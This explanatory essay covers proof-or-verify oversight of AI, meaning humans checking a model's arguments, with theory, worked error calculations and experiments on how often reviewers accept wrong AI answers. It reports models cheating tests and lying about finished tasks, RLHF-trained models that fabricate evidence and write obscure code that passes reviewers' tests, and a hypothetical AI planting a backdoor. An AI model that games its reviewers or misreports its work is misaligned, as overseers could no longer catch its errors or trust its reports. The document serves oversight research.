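# Proof-or-verify oversight: relying on a human to check an AI's argument, and how debate tries to reduce that reliance

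## What is proof-or-verify oversight?

Proof-or-verify oversight is a way of supervising an AI model in which the model gives an answer with an argument for it, and a person checks the argument to decide whether to accept the answer. The person doesn't have to find the answer themselves, which saves a lot of work when the question is hard, but the method is only as reliable as their checking.

Suppose a conference organiser asks a language model whether a long schedule contains any conflicts. The model answers no, and explains that it compared every session with the availability of its speakers and room and found no clash. The organiser could check this by redoing the whole comparison, but that would defeat most of the purpose of asking. Finding the explanation sensible is only weak evidence that the answer is right, because a model that had overlooked a clash could write the same explanation.

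The organiser can usefully check individual parts of the schedule. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) uses a similar schedule as its running example, where a speaker named Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sits on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. Anyone who compares the two entries can see the conflict, whatever the model has written about it. One failed check is enough to reject the claim that the schedule meets every requirement, but accepting that claim is harder. If the schedule has 200 separate requirements and breaks one of them, a single random check has a 1 in 200 chance of finding the fault, and twenty random checks still miss it about nine times in ten.

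### What people can do, and what they can only judge

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) sort tasks by how much help a human supervisor can give. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture or steering a robotic gripper to pick up a block, and a model can learn these by imitation. People can't perform other tasks but can recognise a good result, as when a robot does a backflip with a body that no human could operate. For these tasks, trainers let the model try things and reward the attempts that people approve of.

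For other tasks, people cannot judge even the finished result without help, because they do not understand the behaviour or because the answer has a flaw too subtle for them to notice. For example, when the program AlphaZero picks a strong move in the board game Go, only a player of roughly its own strength can tell how good the move is. Researchers call the problem of supervising such tasks scalable oversight. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes the usual strategy as reducing hard problems to easier ones that humans can judge reliably.

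Proof-or-verify oversight is for tasks that people cannot do but can judge. Irving and colleagues compare these tasks to NP, a class of problems from the theory of computation. The class P contains the questions a computer can answer quickly, while NP contains those where a computer can quickly confirm a "yes" given the right evidence. For instance, finding a divisor of an enormous number may take a very long time, but confirming one takes a single division. H stands for the human's judgement, treated as a quick procedure that returns 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". For a task that people can do, the answer to a question q is H(q). For a task that people can only judge, the model looks for some x, an answer plus whatever supports it, such that H(q, x) = 1.

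The search can stop at any argument x that the human H accepts, so the scheme depends on H's judgement. If H accepts only good arguments, finding one settles the question. But if H also accepts some bad arguments, those score 1 too, and the search doesn't favour the good ones.

### Where people already work this way

Training is one place where humans check a model's answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score the answers, which often come with explanations, and training pushes the model towards answers that score well. If a rater approves a wrong answer, the harm extends beyond that answer, because the approval teaches the model to give similar ones.

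Code review is another example. In April 2026, Pichai (2026) reported in *Cloud Next ‘26* that AI generates 75% of new code at Google, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approve it. It is harder to find out how carefully engineers check such code before approving it. The best recent figures come from the publisher LeadDev's survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, according to Kerner (2026) in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*. Inc. Russia, a business outlet, reports that 82% said staff still review most or all AI-generated code by hand, but 58% said reviewers grasp only its general intent. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, which measured confidence, not missed bugs. Still, the 82% and 58%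 figures together suggest that reviewers often approve code without fully understanding it.

Mathematicians now have to check AI arguments too. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) object that human attention for checking them is limited. For one 1,147-page proof on the mathematical foundations of particle physics, OpenAI appointed a committee of five physicists. Its members want to be convinced that the proof is correct before they release it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

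### The name, and other people's names for it

"Proof-or-verify oversight" is a descriptive label, not a standard term. The phrase goes back to Bowman (2023), *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk by Samuel Bowman, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic. He described a "proof-or-verify setup" in which a language model generates an argument and "the human is checking OK if it looks good". He brought it up to say that he did not want to rely on it alone.

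Other researchers use different terms, with slightly different meanings. Irving and colleagues use "direct judging" for a person ruling on an answer without an opposing model to help. Cryptographers speak of single-prover protocols. In the version in *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), an efficient algorithm is the verifier and consults a human on only a few points. Zhang and colleagues make the human the verifier and allow for the human's mistakes, which is closer to the organiser's situation.

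Consultancy is an experimental set-up from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi, Rein and colleagues, 2023). Experimenters assign an answer to one adviser, human or AI, who argues for it whether or not it is right, while a judge asks questions. Consultancy is harsher than ordinary use, since an adviser with the wrong answer has to defend it. It is a reasonable model of a system that favors approval over accuracy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses it to simulate the signal a model gets from RLHF.

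### Prover, checker, soundness, completeness

The prover is the model that produces the argument. The checker, called the "verifier" in theory papers, reads a single prover's argument and accepts or rejects it. The judge is the person or model that decides after a debate or a consultancy.

A program can also do the checking. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He published the proof, which is far too long for any human to read, as roughly 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a small program checks every logical step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reported that Lean's developers ran the checker and declared full confidence in the result. This works when somebody can state the claim in a formal language.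 Chen and colleagues give the example of a long legal contract, whose correctness depends on human judgement, so a person has to do at least some of the checking.

How good a checker is depends on its soundness and completeness. Both terms come from the study of interactive proofs, which computer scientists began in the 1980s to learn how a weak verifier can safely deal with a powerful prover it has no reason to trust. Soundness means that the checker accepts a false claim only with small probability, whatever the prover says. Completeness means that the checker accepts a true claim with high probability when the prover argues for it honestly. A useful checker needs both, since it could be perfectly sound by rejecting every claim or perfectly complete by accepting every claim.

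Soundness must hold whatever the prover says, so it is a much stronger property than a high average rate of catching faulty arguments. A reviewer who catches 95% of the faulty arguments in a test may still accept a model's false claims more than 5% of the time, because the model may write faulty arguments unlike those collected for the test.

### Infallible and robust

In a talk, Bowman worried that the set-up depends on human reasoning being "robust and reliable, infallible". Robustness and infallibility are different demands. An infallible checker is never wrong, while a robust one stays right even when someone has chosen the arguments to win approval.

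All human checkers make mistakes, and institutions have long managed despite this. The mathematician Tim Gehrunger points out in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) that peer review did not guarantee error-free papers before AI. An organiser who misreads one entry in fifty, regardless of what the model writes, is fallible, but the model cannot exploit those mistakes.

A code reviewer might catch nearly every bug except those involving time zones. This blind spot does little harm when colleagues write the code, and the reviewer's record looks excellent. But if training rewards a model for this reviewer's approval, code with time-zone bugs earns the reward and code with other bugs does not, so over time the bugs that remain are the ones the reviewer cannot see. This can happen without any intention to deceive. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts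 the same pattern when AI agents do safety research, with optimisation concentrating their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

Irving and colleagues saw a small version of this in an experiment where the judge was a program trained to recognise handwritten digits from six visible pixels. When the experimenters picked the pixels at random, the program's errors were fairly scattered. When one player picked pixels to mislead it and an honest opponent picked the others, the lies that succeeded clustered on eights and nines. A classifier is not a person, but the experiment illustrates how a deliberate search can turn a judge's scattered errors into a few that can be reliably exploited.

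### Random and systematic error

How much a checker's mistakes matter therefore depends on what kind they are. Random errors vary from one attempt to the next, so repeating the check helps. If each checker is wrong one time in ten, independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong about 2.8% of the time and a majority of five less than 1%. Chen and colleagues suggest this sort of repetition, either by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

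A systematic error is a mistake that people make repeatedly in the same place. If five people share it, all five will vote for the wrong answer. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn that human evaluators' biases can produce such errors in oversight. Irving and colleagues name a plausible cause, belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. An organiser who drew up a schedule and is sure it is clean will judge the model's claim of "no conflicts" leniently, and so will the colleagues who helped.

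UK AISI's post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* explains that more samples can average out noise in people's answers, but when people are systematically wrong, a protocol has to find different questions to ask them. It doesn't help much if these errors are rare among the questions people normally meet, because trained models can steer people towards the questions they get wrong.

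### What the argument need not show

The argument doesn't have to be a true account of how the model reached its answer. The model may have guessed that the schedule was clean and put the comparison together afterwards. If the entries it cites match the organiser's own records, the comparison is still evidence, just as a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how its author found it. Zhang and colleagues call this verifiability without transparency. They also stress that a plausible explanation can leave out what actually drove the model's answer, so it may mislead a person who takes it as an account of the model's reasoning.

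Proof-or-verify oversight ignores the model's inner workings, so a checked argument gives the organiser a reason to believe one claim but little reason to trust the model on the next question, where they will have to check again.

In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to make the human's checking easier. A second model argues against the first in front of a human judge, and each model is rewarded for winning. The researchers hope the two models will narrow their disagreement to a point simple enough for the judge to settle, so that the human no longer has to find the flaw in a whole argument alone.

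## What must be true of the human checker for it to work?

Proof-or-verify oversight saves work only if checking an argument takes much less work than producing one. It is safe only if the checker rarely accepts a bad argument, even when the model has had many chances to find one that gets through. A checker can meet one condition but not the other.

### Why checking can be easier than producing

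The best reason to expect that checking an answer is easier than finding one comes from NP, a class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a witness, a short piece of evidence that confirms it. A wedding planner who has to seat 200 guests at 20 tables, with no two feuding relatives together, might search for weeks for a seating plan. The finished plan is the witness, and checking it takes perhaps an hour.

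Anyone who can test a plan can also produce one, by proposing plans and testing each until one passes. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that the extra work of producing a plan, compared with checking one, is therefore the work of searching. The P versus NP question is whether some method could always avoid this search, and most computer scientists believe that none can.

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that checking work is easier than producing it, and that this holds far beyond formal problems. People can compare smartphones they could never build, and spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in. He also estimated that a paper at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet reviewing committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject.

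That figure is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the decisions are correct, since two committees that overlook the same kind of flaw will agree about it.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) compares writing and checking more directly, in mathematics. Three AI models wrote solutions to very hard problems and then checked their own solutions step by step, and human annotators supplied the correct verdicts. Each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. This is a low bar, because a checker that approved every step without reading it would score exactly the share of steps that were correct. The models did better than that, but the comparison doesn't show how many of the wrong steps they caught.

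### When checking costs almost as much as writing

Some claims can't be confirmed with a short piece of evidence. Someone who claims that a program has a security hole can show the input that triggers it, and anyone can confirm the claim by running the program, but there is usually no comparably short way to show that a program has no holes. A model that submits its work for approval is normally claiming that nothing is wrong with it, which is like claiming that a program has no holes.

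Leike concedes part of this. He writes that if reviewers won't run a piece of code because it might do damage, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. He also expects people to have more trouble checking work designed to deceive them. A malicious AI could plant a backdoor in another model just by controlling the random numbers used in that model's training, and a reviewer who had never heard of the trick would see nothing wrong with the code.

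In *The Shape of Math To Come*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich (2025) imagines an AI system that writes 100 research papers a day, 99 of them correct. He would not rely on it, because he would have to read all 100 to find the flawed one, and checking a research paper may not be much easier than writing it. He couldn't build on the 99 good theorems until he had checked them, and by then he might as well have worked out the mathematics himself. His complaint is mostly about the labour of checking. If he missed 5% of flawed papers, one would get past him only about every twenty days, but checking would take all his time.

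According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the old intuition that a solution is easier to check than to produce is now reversed in programming, because coding agents easily produce complex candidate solutions and checking them reliably has become the harder job.

The gap therefore depends on the task. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Joe Carlsmith is most hopeful about automating the kinds of safety research that people can evaluate well. Differing views on how wide the gap usually is also contribute to broader disagreements about AI. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth attributes most of his differences with Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, to what he sees as Christiano's belief that solutions are generally easy to verify.

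### What the theory assumes

Theorists usually begin with an idealised checker. In a classical interactive proof, the verifier is an algorithm that makes every check correctly. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* models the human as someone who can reliably solve every problem in P, the class of problems that computers can solve quickly. One reader objected in the comments that they could solve small instances of hard NP problems but could not multiply a trillion numbers, although that task is in P. Complexity classes describe how work grows with the size of a problem, but they don't account for a person's limited time and attention, or for their mistakes.

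Zhang and colleagues build the slips into the theory. The claim under review stays fixed. In each round the person chooses a check, the model supplies the details it needs, and the person carries it out. Two numbers describe how a round can go wrong:

- **q** is the highest chance that a false claim passes the check when the person carries it out correctly, whatever the model answers.
- **c** is the lowest chance that the person carries it out correctly, so 1 − c is the most they can slip.

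A false claim always fails when the check exposes the fault and the person makes no mistake. This happens with probability at least c(1 − q), so a false claim passes with probability at most p = 1 − c(1 − q).

The person keeps a score that starts at 1 and multiplies it by 1/p after each pass. They reject the claim after a single failure and accept it once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest chance they will tolerate of accepting a false claim. If δ is 5%, the score has to reach 20.

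The soundness theorem guarantees that the person accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, however the model adapts its answers. A false claim passes each check with probability at most p, and a pass multiplies the score by 1/p, so the score cannot rise on average. A score that starts at 1 and does not rise on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20.

If the model gives an adequate answer with probability at least a in each round, and acceptance takes n passes, the completeness theorem guarantees that the person accepts a true claim with probability at least (a × c)ⁿ.

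Extra rounds make it harder for a false claim to get through, since pⁿ shrinks as n grows. They also make it harder for a true claim, which has to survive every round without a slip from either side, so (a × c)ⁿ shrinks too. If the reviewer has a fixed amount of effort, each extra check gets less of it, so c falls and (a × c)ⁿ shrinks further.

### Checking a matrix product

Matrices are grids of numbers, and multiplying two large ones takes a lot of arithmetic. Suppose a model claims that the product of A and B is C. The checker can test this claim with a quick random method that the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found in the 1970s. The checker multiplies B by a random list of 0s and 1s, multiplies A by the result, then multiplies C by the same list and compares the two answers.

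If C is right, the answers always match. If C has a wrong entry in, say, its seventh column, then whatever the other numbers in the list are, at least one of the two possible values for the seventh number (0 or 1) exposes the error. A wrong product therefore passes with probability at most 1/2, and five fresh lists bring that down to at most 1/32, about 3%.

The table shows two worst cases for a checker who sometimes makes mistakes, one where every mistake passes a wrong product and one where every mistake rejects a right one. It assumes that the model always answers adequately.

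| Checks | Wrong product accepted, 2% slips | Right product accepted, 2% slips | Wrong product accepted, 10% slips | Right product accepted, 10% slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 98% | 55% | 90% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 90% | 5.0% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.12% | 82% | 0.25% | 35% |
| 20 | under 0.001% | 67% | under 0.001% | 12% |

Slips barely weaken the protection against wrong products, but they cause the checker to reject many right ones. At a 10% slip rate, five checks reject about four right products in ten. In practice a person would redo the arithmetic after a failure, which avoids most of these wrong rejections if the slips are random. It avoids far fewer if the model's layout is confusing and makes the person slip again.

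Zhang and colleagues also compare five of these random checks with one full multiplication, for matrices with 20 rows and 20 columns. They set targets of at most 5% for accepting a wrong product and 10% for rejecting a right one. They assume that a person doing the whole multiplication goes wrong about 6% of the time, which misses the first target. Five random checks meet both targets, but four accept wrong products too often and six reject right ones too often. This advantage depends on how demanding they assume the full multiplication is, since it would also meet both targets if it were half as demanding.

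The matrix test works unusually well because a single wrong entry shows up in at least half of all random tests. An error in a conference schedule shows up in far fewer. For a schedule with 100 requirements and a 10% slip rate, Zhang and colleagues calculate that the score needs 332 passes to reach 20, and a perfect schedule would have less than one chance in a trillion of passing all of them. Checking all 100 requirements once would be far quicker. A long research argument is usually more like the schedule than the matrix, and often nobody has a complete list of what could be wrong with it.

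The slip rate is also hard to determine, because the theorems need c to hold after every possible conversation, including one where the model answers truthfully but arranges its answers so that the reviewer is more likely to misread them. A reviewer's average success rate doesn't show that c holds in every such case.

Nobody has yet measured these numbers with people. Zhang and colleagues report only simulations in which one AI model questions another, with no prescribed checks. When Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 on graduate-level science, it accepted 67% of Sonnet's correct first answers unchanged and 15% of the wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. More rounds do not improve a review that fails to separate true claims from false ones.

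### Many tries against one checker

The guarantee covers one review of one fixed claim. If the model revises a rejected answer and resubmits it, a new review begins, and the theorems do not limit the chance that at least one of many reviews goes wrong.

That chance grows quickly with the number of wrong arguments. The table shows the chance that at least one gets through if the checker has an independent 5% chance of accepting each.

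| Wrong arguments submitted | One checker | Two independent checkers | Two checkers with the same blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.25% | 5% |
| 14 | 51% | 3.4% | 51% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 22% | 99.4% |

Repeated tries happen when a user keeps asking for another answer until one looks convincing, or when a coding agent keeps revising its work until a reviewer approves it. Training involves far more tries than either.

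The chance that an accepted argument is right depends on how often the model is right, as well as on how accurate the checker is. Suppose the checker accepts 95% of right arguments and 5% of wrong ones. If one argument in ten is right, about a third of the accepted arguments are wrong. If one in a hundred is right, 84% of them are wrong. A checker's approval is therefore least reliable on the hardest questions, where the model is right least often and people most want its help.

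An organisation can compensate by counting the attempts and making each review stricter. To keep the total risk near 5% over 100 tries, each review has to accept a wrong argument at most 0.05% of the time. With 2% slips, the matrix test then needs twelve checks instead of five, and a correct product passes about 78% of the time.

Even a rare shared blind spot limits what extra reviewers can add. Suppose one wrong argument in a hundred falls into a blind spot that all reviewers share, and each reviewer also accepts another 4% at random. Two reviewers together accept about 1.2% of wrong arguments, and ten together still accept 1%. Given 100 wrong arguments, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets past all ten reviewers.

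In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026), researchers at UK AISI expect this sort of overlap when AI agents do safety research, because agents that share weights and training data are likely to make related mistakes. Their example is ten papers that each give some evidence that a new model is not secretly pursuing its own goals. Together, the ten results would be reassuring if they were independent, but they may be worth little more than one if they all assume the same theory of how models behave.

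### Do errors gather where reviewers are least likely to look?

The UK AISI researchers worry more that when a model is trained on reviewers' approval, the errors that remain are the ones reviewers miss, as the time-zone bugs illustrated. They add that further training may make these errors even harder to spot.

Suppose, for example, that half of a model's arguments are correct. Of the wrong ones, 95% contain an obvious error, which the checker misses 1% of the time, and 5% contain a subtle error, which the checker misses 80% of the time. The checker therefore accepts about 5% of wrong arguments. Suppose also that the checker approves 95% of correct arguments, and that training makes each kind of argument more or less common in proportion to how often the checker approves it.

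One round of training against an imperfect checker removes nine-tenths of the model's errors, leaving 95% of its arguments right. But four-fifths of the remaining errors are subtle, and the same checker now accepts 65% of wrong arguments, up from 5%. Anyone still relying on the 5% figure would greatly overestimate how reliable the reviews are.

The results are worse for harder tasks. If only one argument in a hundred was right at the start, one round leaves 16% right and 68% subtly wrong. This is the relevant case for the UK AISI argument, which concerns tasks without clear standards where human judgement is systematically flawed. The argument is much weaker for tasks where a model finds right answers about as easily as convincing wrong ones.

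The effect also requires errors that a model can learn to exploit. In a simulation reported in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a noisy checker picked the candidate it scored highest, though its scores had a correlation of only 0.5 with true quality. With 4,096 candidates, it still achieved half the improvement that a perfect checker would have. Its random errors wasted effort but did not make the results worse. The same paper cites an experiment in which Gao and colleagues (2023) optimised against a fixed reward model, a program trained to predict what people will approve. The scores it gave kept rising while true quality peaked and then fell.

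People disagree about which of these outcomes safety research resembles. In the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one reader objected that selecting research that looks promising to a human reviewer automatically rewards strategies for fooling that reviewer. Another replied that the size of this problem is unclear and depends on the technical field.

The UK AISI researchers cite evidence that models present failed work as success. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 lied about finishing such a task in 29% of samples. But because people caught these errors, these findings cannot show where uncaught errors are concentrated. The researchers acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. They predict that errors will be concentrated, but report no experiment that measures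 this.

They also describe another way a reviewer can miss a mistake. An AI agent might save a test for deceptive behaviour in a file called scheming_test.py, which would let the model under test recognise the test. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer who learned what to look for from human mistakes may not think to check for it. Training has not hidden this mistake, and a reviewer who knew about it could easily fix it.

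A reviewer's record cannot show how serious the problem is, because it omits errors that nobody noticed. Measuring the problem requires someone who independently knows the right answer. The UK AISI researchers propose having one team use an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. They also suggest giving non-experts problems that experts can already judge, and using the experts' verdicts to identify the mistakes the non-experts missed.

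## How often do people accept a wrong argument?

The calculations so far mostly assumed a checker who accepts 5% of wrong arguments. In experiments, people who read a single model's answer and argument have accepted about 30% to 70% of the wrong ones, depending on the task, the time they had and the model. Most of these experiments offer two options, so a person flipping a coin would accept half.

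A reviewer's overall score may not show how often they accept wrong arguments. If a model is right nine times in ten, a person who approves everything it writes scores 90% while accepting every wrong answer. To show that people are checking, an experiment has to compare them with someone who always agrees with the model, and some encouraging results look weaker after that comparison.

### Checking or just agreeing

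In 2022, Bowman and colleagues had people answer hard multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable language model. The pairs did better than either the people or the model alone, and Bowman's team suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia and colleagues later reexamined the transcripts and found that on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended up with a wrong one. People did best on the questions where they sent no messages.

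Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants often answered a question themselves when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer when they didn't. This strategy can make the pair more accurate than either partner alone, even if no one checks an argument. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model is right on 70% of them, whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they get 30% plus 70% of the remaining 70%, or 79%. In general, if the person knows a share k of the answers and the model is right on a share m, the pair beats the model by k(1 − m). That gain shrinks as the model improves, and it is zero on questions the person can't answer, which are the questions scalable oversight is supposed to handle.

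The transcripts fit this explanation but don't prove it, because people probably questioned the model most about the hardest questions and would have got more of those wrong anyway. The other task in the 2022 study was reading comprehension, with five minutes for a long story. Participants had no prior knowledge to rely on, and the reanalysis found no link between the number of messages and accuracy, so it doesn't undermine the pairs' success on that task.

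### Twenty minutes of research per question

In the first of two experiments, Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people online, who each answered four two-option questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who could question it freely were right 69% of the time, so their involvement made the answers worse. Another group, who also read short arguments for both options, got 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

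The main experiment gave people a much better chance of spotting a wrong argument. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in Britain and gave each of them 48 questions over several weeks, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, participants gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and argument, and gave a second estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using other AI systems, and gave a final estimate. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Half of them also received six questions that GPT-4 wrote to help them test its answer.

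The group with the extra questions got 73% right and the group without them got 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 was right on 75%, so after about sixteen hours of research each, people in both groups scored about the same as if they had accepted every answer unread. The study was large enough to reliably detect a gain of about four questions in 48, but it could have missed a smaller one.

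Doing research also made people more confident in the model's wrong answers. This can be reasonable in a single case, because a search that turns up no objection is some evidence that the answer is right. But if people weigh what they find correctly, their confidence in wrong answers should fall on average, and here it rose. Their confidence in right answers rose more, so the research was still of some use.

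Participants' explanations suggest that many became surer of the model's answer when they found nothing that contradicted it. One wrote that no information "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct, probably contributed too, since some participants said they leaned towards the AI because it is usually right.

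GPT-4's suggested questions didn't help people avoid this. A model that has misunderstood a question is poorly placed to suggest where its own answer might be wrong. In the twelve cases where GPT-4 was wrong, specialists judged that only 39% of its suggestions would steer a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. One participant checked each suggestion against the model's answer and took their agreement as confirmation.

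These people saw the model's answer before they researched it, as reviewers usually do. Recchia and colleagues suspect that the same bias can appear even when reviewers only guess a model's answer. Someone who has to decide whether a capable model is safe may already believe it is, because it has been right about so much else. The researchers also knew of no published test in which human judges overseeing a frontier model did better with an oversight method than by reading the model's own best answer.

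### When the explanation is wrong

Earlier work on fact-checking shows more clearly how people treat right and wrong explanations. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 claims each. The claims were written to fool readers, and half were true. One true claim was that Neptune has more than 13 moons and only one spacecraft has visited it. Some participants saw the claim alone, while others also saw passages from Wikipedia, an explanation by GPT-3.5, or both. The explanation included a verdict, which was right for 78% of the claims.

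| What participants saw | Accuracy when the explanation was right | Accuracy when the explanation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| The model's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

The first two groups never saw the explanation, so their rows show how hard the same claims were without it. People with explanations were about as accurate as people with passages (74% against 73%) and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the model was wrong, they accepted its verdict 65% of the time. They would have scored slightly higher, 78%, by agreeing with the model every time.

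Their approval was therefore only weak evidence that an explanation was right. They accepted 87% of right explanations and 65% of wrong ones. About 83% of the explanations they accepted were right, compared with 78% of all the explanations. That improvement of five percentage points is very small for an organisation that uses human approval as a safety check.

Si and colleagues found that showing people the source passages along with the model's explanation did not significantly improve their accuracy when the explanation was wrong. Accuracy was 43%, compared with 35% with the explanation alone, and people took as long as they did with the passages alone. When the model argued both for and against each claim, accuracy rose to 56% on the claims that the single explanation got wrong, but fell to 73% on the claims it got right.

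When people did reject a wrong explanation, about 41% of the time it was because the explanation contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 called a claim about the judge Charles Evans Hughes false, then gave details of his death and burial that supported the claim. Better models presumably contradict themselves less often, which would take away the reader's easiest clue.

Zhang and colleagues cite a more promising approach called cognitive forcing, which makes people think through a decision themselves before relying on an AI's advice. In one experiment, it reduced overreliance more than explanations did. But participants in the 106-person study also gave their own estimate first and still grew more confident in wrong answers.

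### Explanations that a person can check

An explanation can be persuasive without giving the reader any way to test it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. In the paper's example, an AI says that a maze has a way through and draws the path, so anyone can check whether the path crosses a wall. If an AI predicts that a defendant will reoffend and lists the factors that mattered most to its prediction, the list describes how the AI reached its answer but doesn't let anyone check whether the answer is right.

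They reviewed earlier experiments on 29 decision tasks, looking for cases where a person working with an AI did better than either did alone. They judged that the explanations allowed verification in only five tasks, and the team did better in all five. The team did not do better in 21 of the others. It did better in the remaining three, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

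This is a neat pattern, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves when reviewing published results. A stricter test would sort the explanations before running the experiments. The fact-checking study also shows that verifiability isn't enough, because people who had the explanation and the passages side by side still accepted most of the wrong explanations.

Even a good explanation may let people verify an answer in only one direction. A valid path proves that the maze can be solved, but an invalid path doesn't prove that it can't be. The same asymmetry applies to the program that has no security holes.

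### Judging one step at a time

If a whole argument is too much to check, one remedy is to split it up. The research organisation Ought tested this approach, which it calls factored evaluation, in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a main claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then supported the main claim with smaller claims, and each of those with quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step. Judges who had not read the review saw one step at a time and rated how likely it was to be valid. The method accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

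There were 24 true claims and 25 false ones. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. The method instead combines several judges' ratings of each step and checks whether the result is high enough. With settings for combining ratings and for the required result that favoured few false acceptances, it accepted one of the 25 false claims but only ten of the 24 true ones. Ought chose these settings after seeing the data, so the one-in-25 figure is optimistic. With another plausible setting, the method accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones.

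Part of the problem was that judges disagreed widely about the same step, and most tended to believe claims, even false ones. The completeness calculations in the previous section would also predict the heavy rejection of true claims, because these arguments had about four steps on average and a true claim could fail at any of them.

In eight of the nine false acceptances, judges failed to notice that some evidence was missing. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and nothing connected that excitement to the film's politics. The second expert could object only by quoting the review, and no quotation could show that this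 connection was missing.

Splitting an argument into steps made each judgement smaller, but many steps were still subtle, and a gap in the evidence is easy to overlook however small the step. Ought proposed letting the second expert object in their own words, which would bring the method closer to debate.

### Arguments from a model trained for approval

The models in these experiments were not optimising their arguments against the people who judged them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied what happens when training rewards approval. They compared people's judgements of two small models before and after RLHF, on two tasks:

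- **Reading comprehension.** A model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 reviewers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage and three minutes.
- **Programming.** A model wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

For reading comprehension, the researchers tried two reward models. One learned from the preferences of a public chatbot site's users, and the other from people's judgements of arguments like the ones in the experiment. For programming, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because reviewers in a pilot study wrote only two or three simple tests per program.

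| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, chatbot users' preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, so most of the extra approval did not reflect better answers. Reviewers had not become lazier. They used the full three minutes on the reading task with both models, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's. The trained reading model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed simple tests. In one pair of wrong programs, the trained model's passed 27% of the benchmark's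 tests and the untrained model's passed 58%. The reviewer could easily find the fault in the untrained model's clearer program, but accepted the worse one after it passed every test they wrote.

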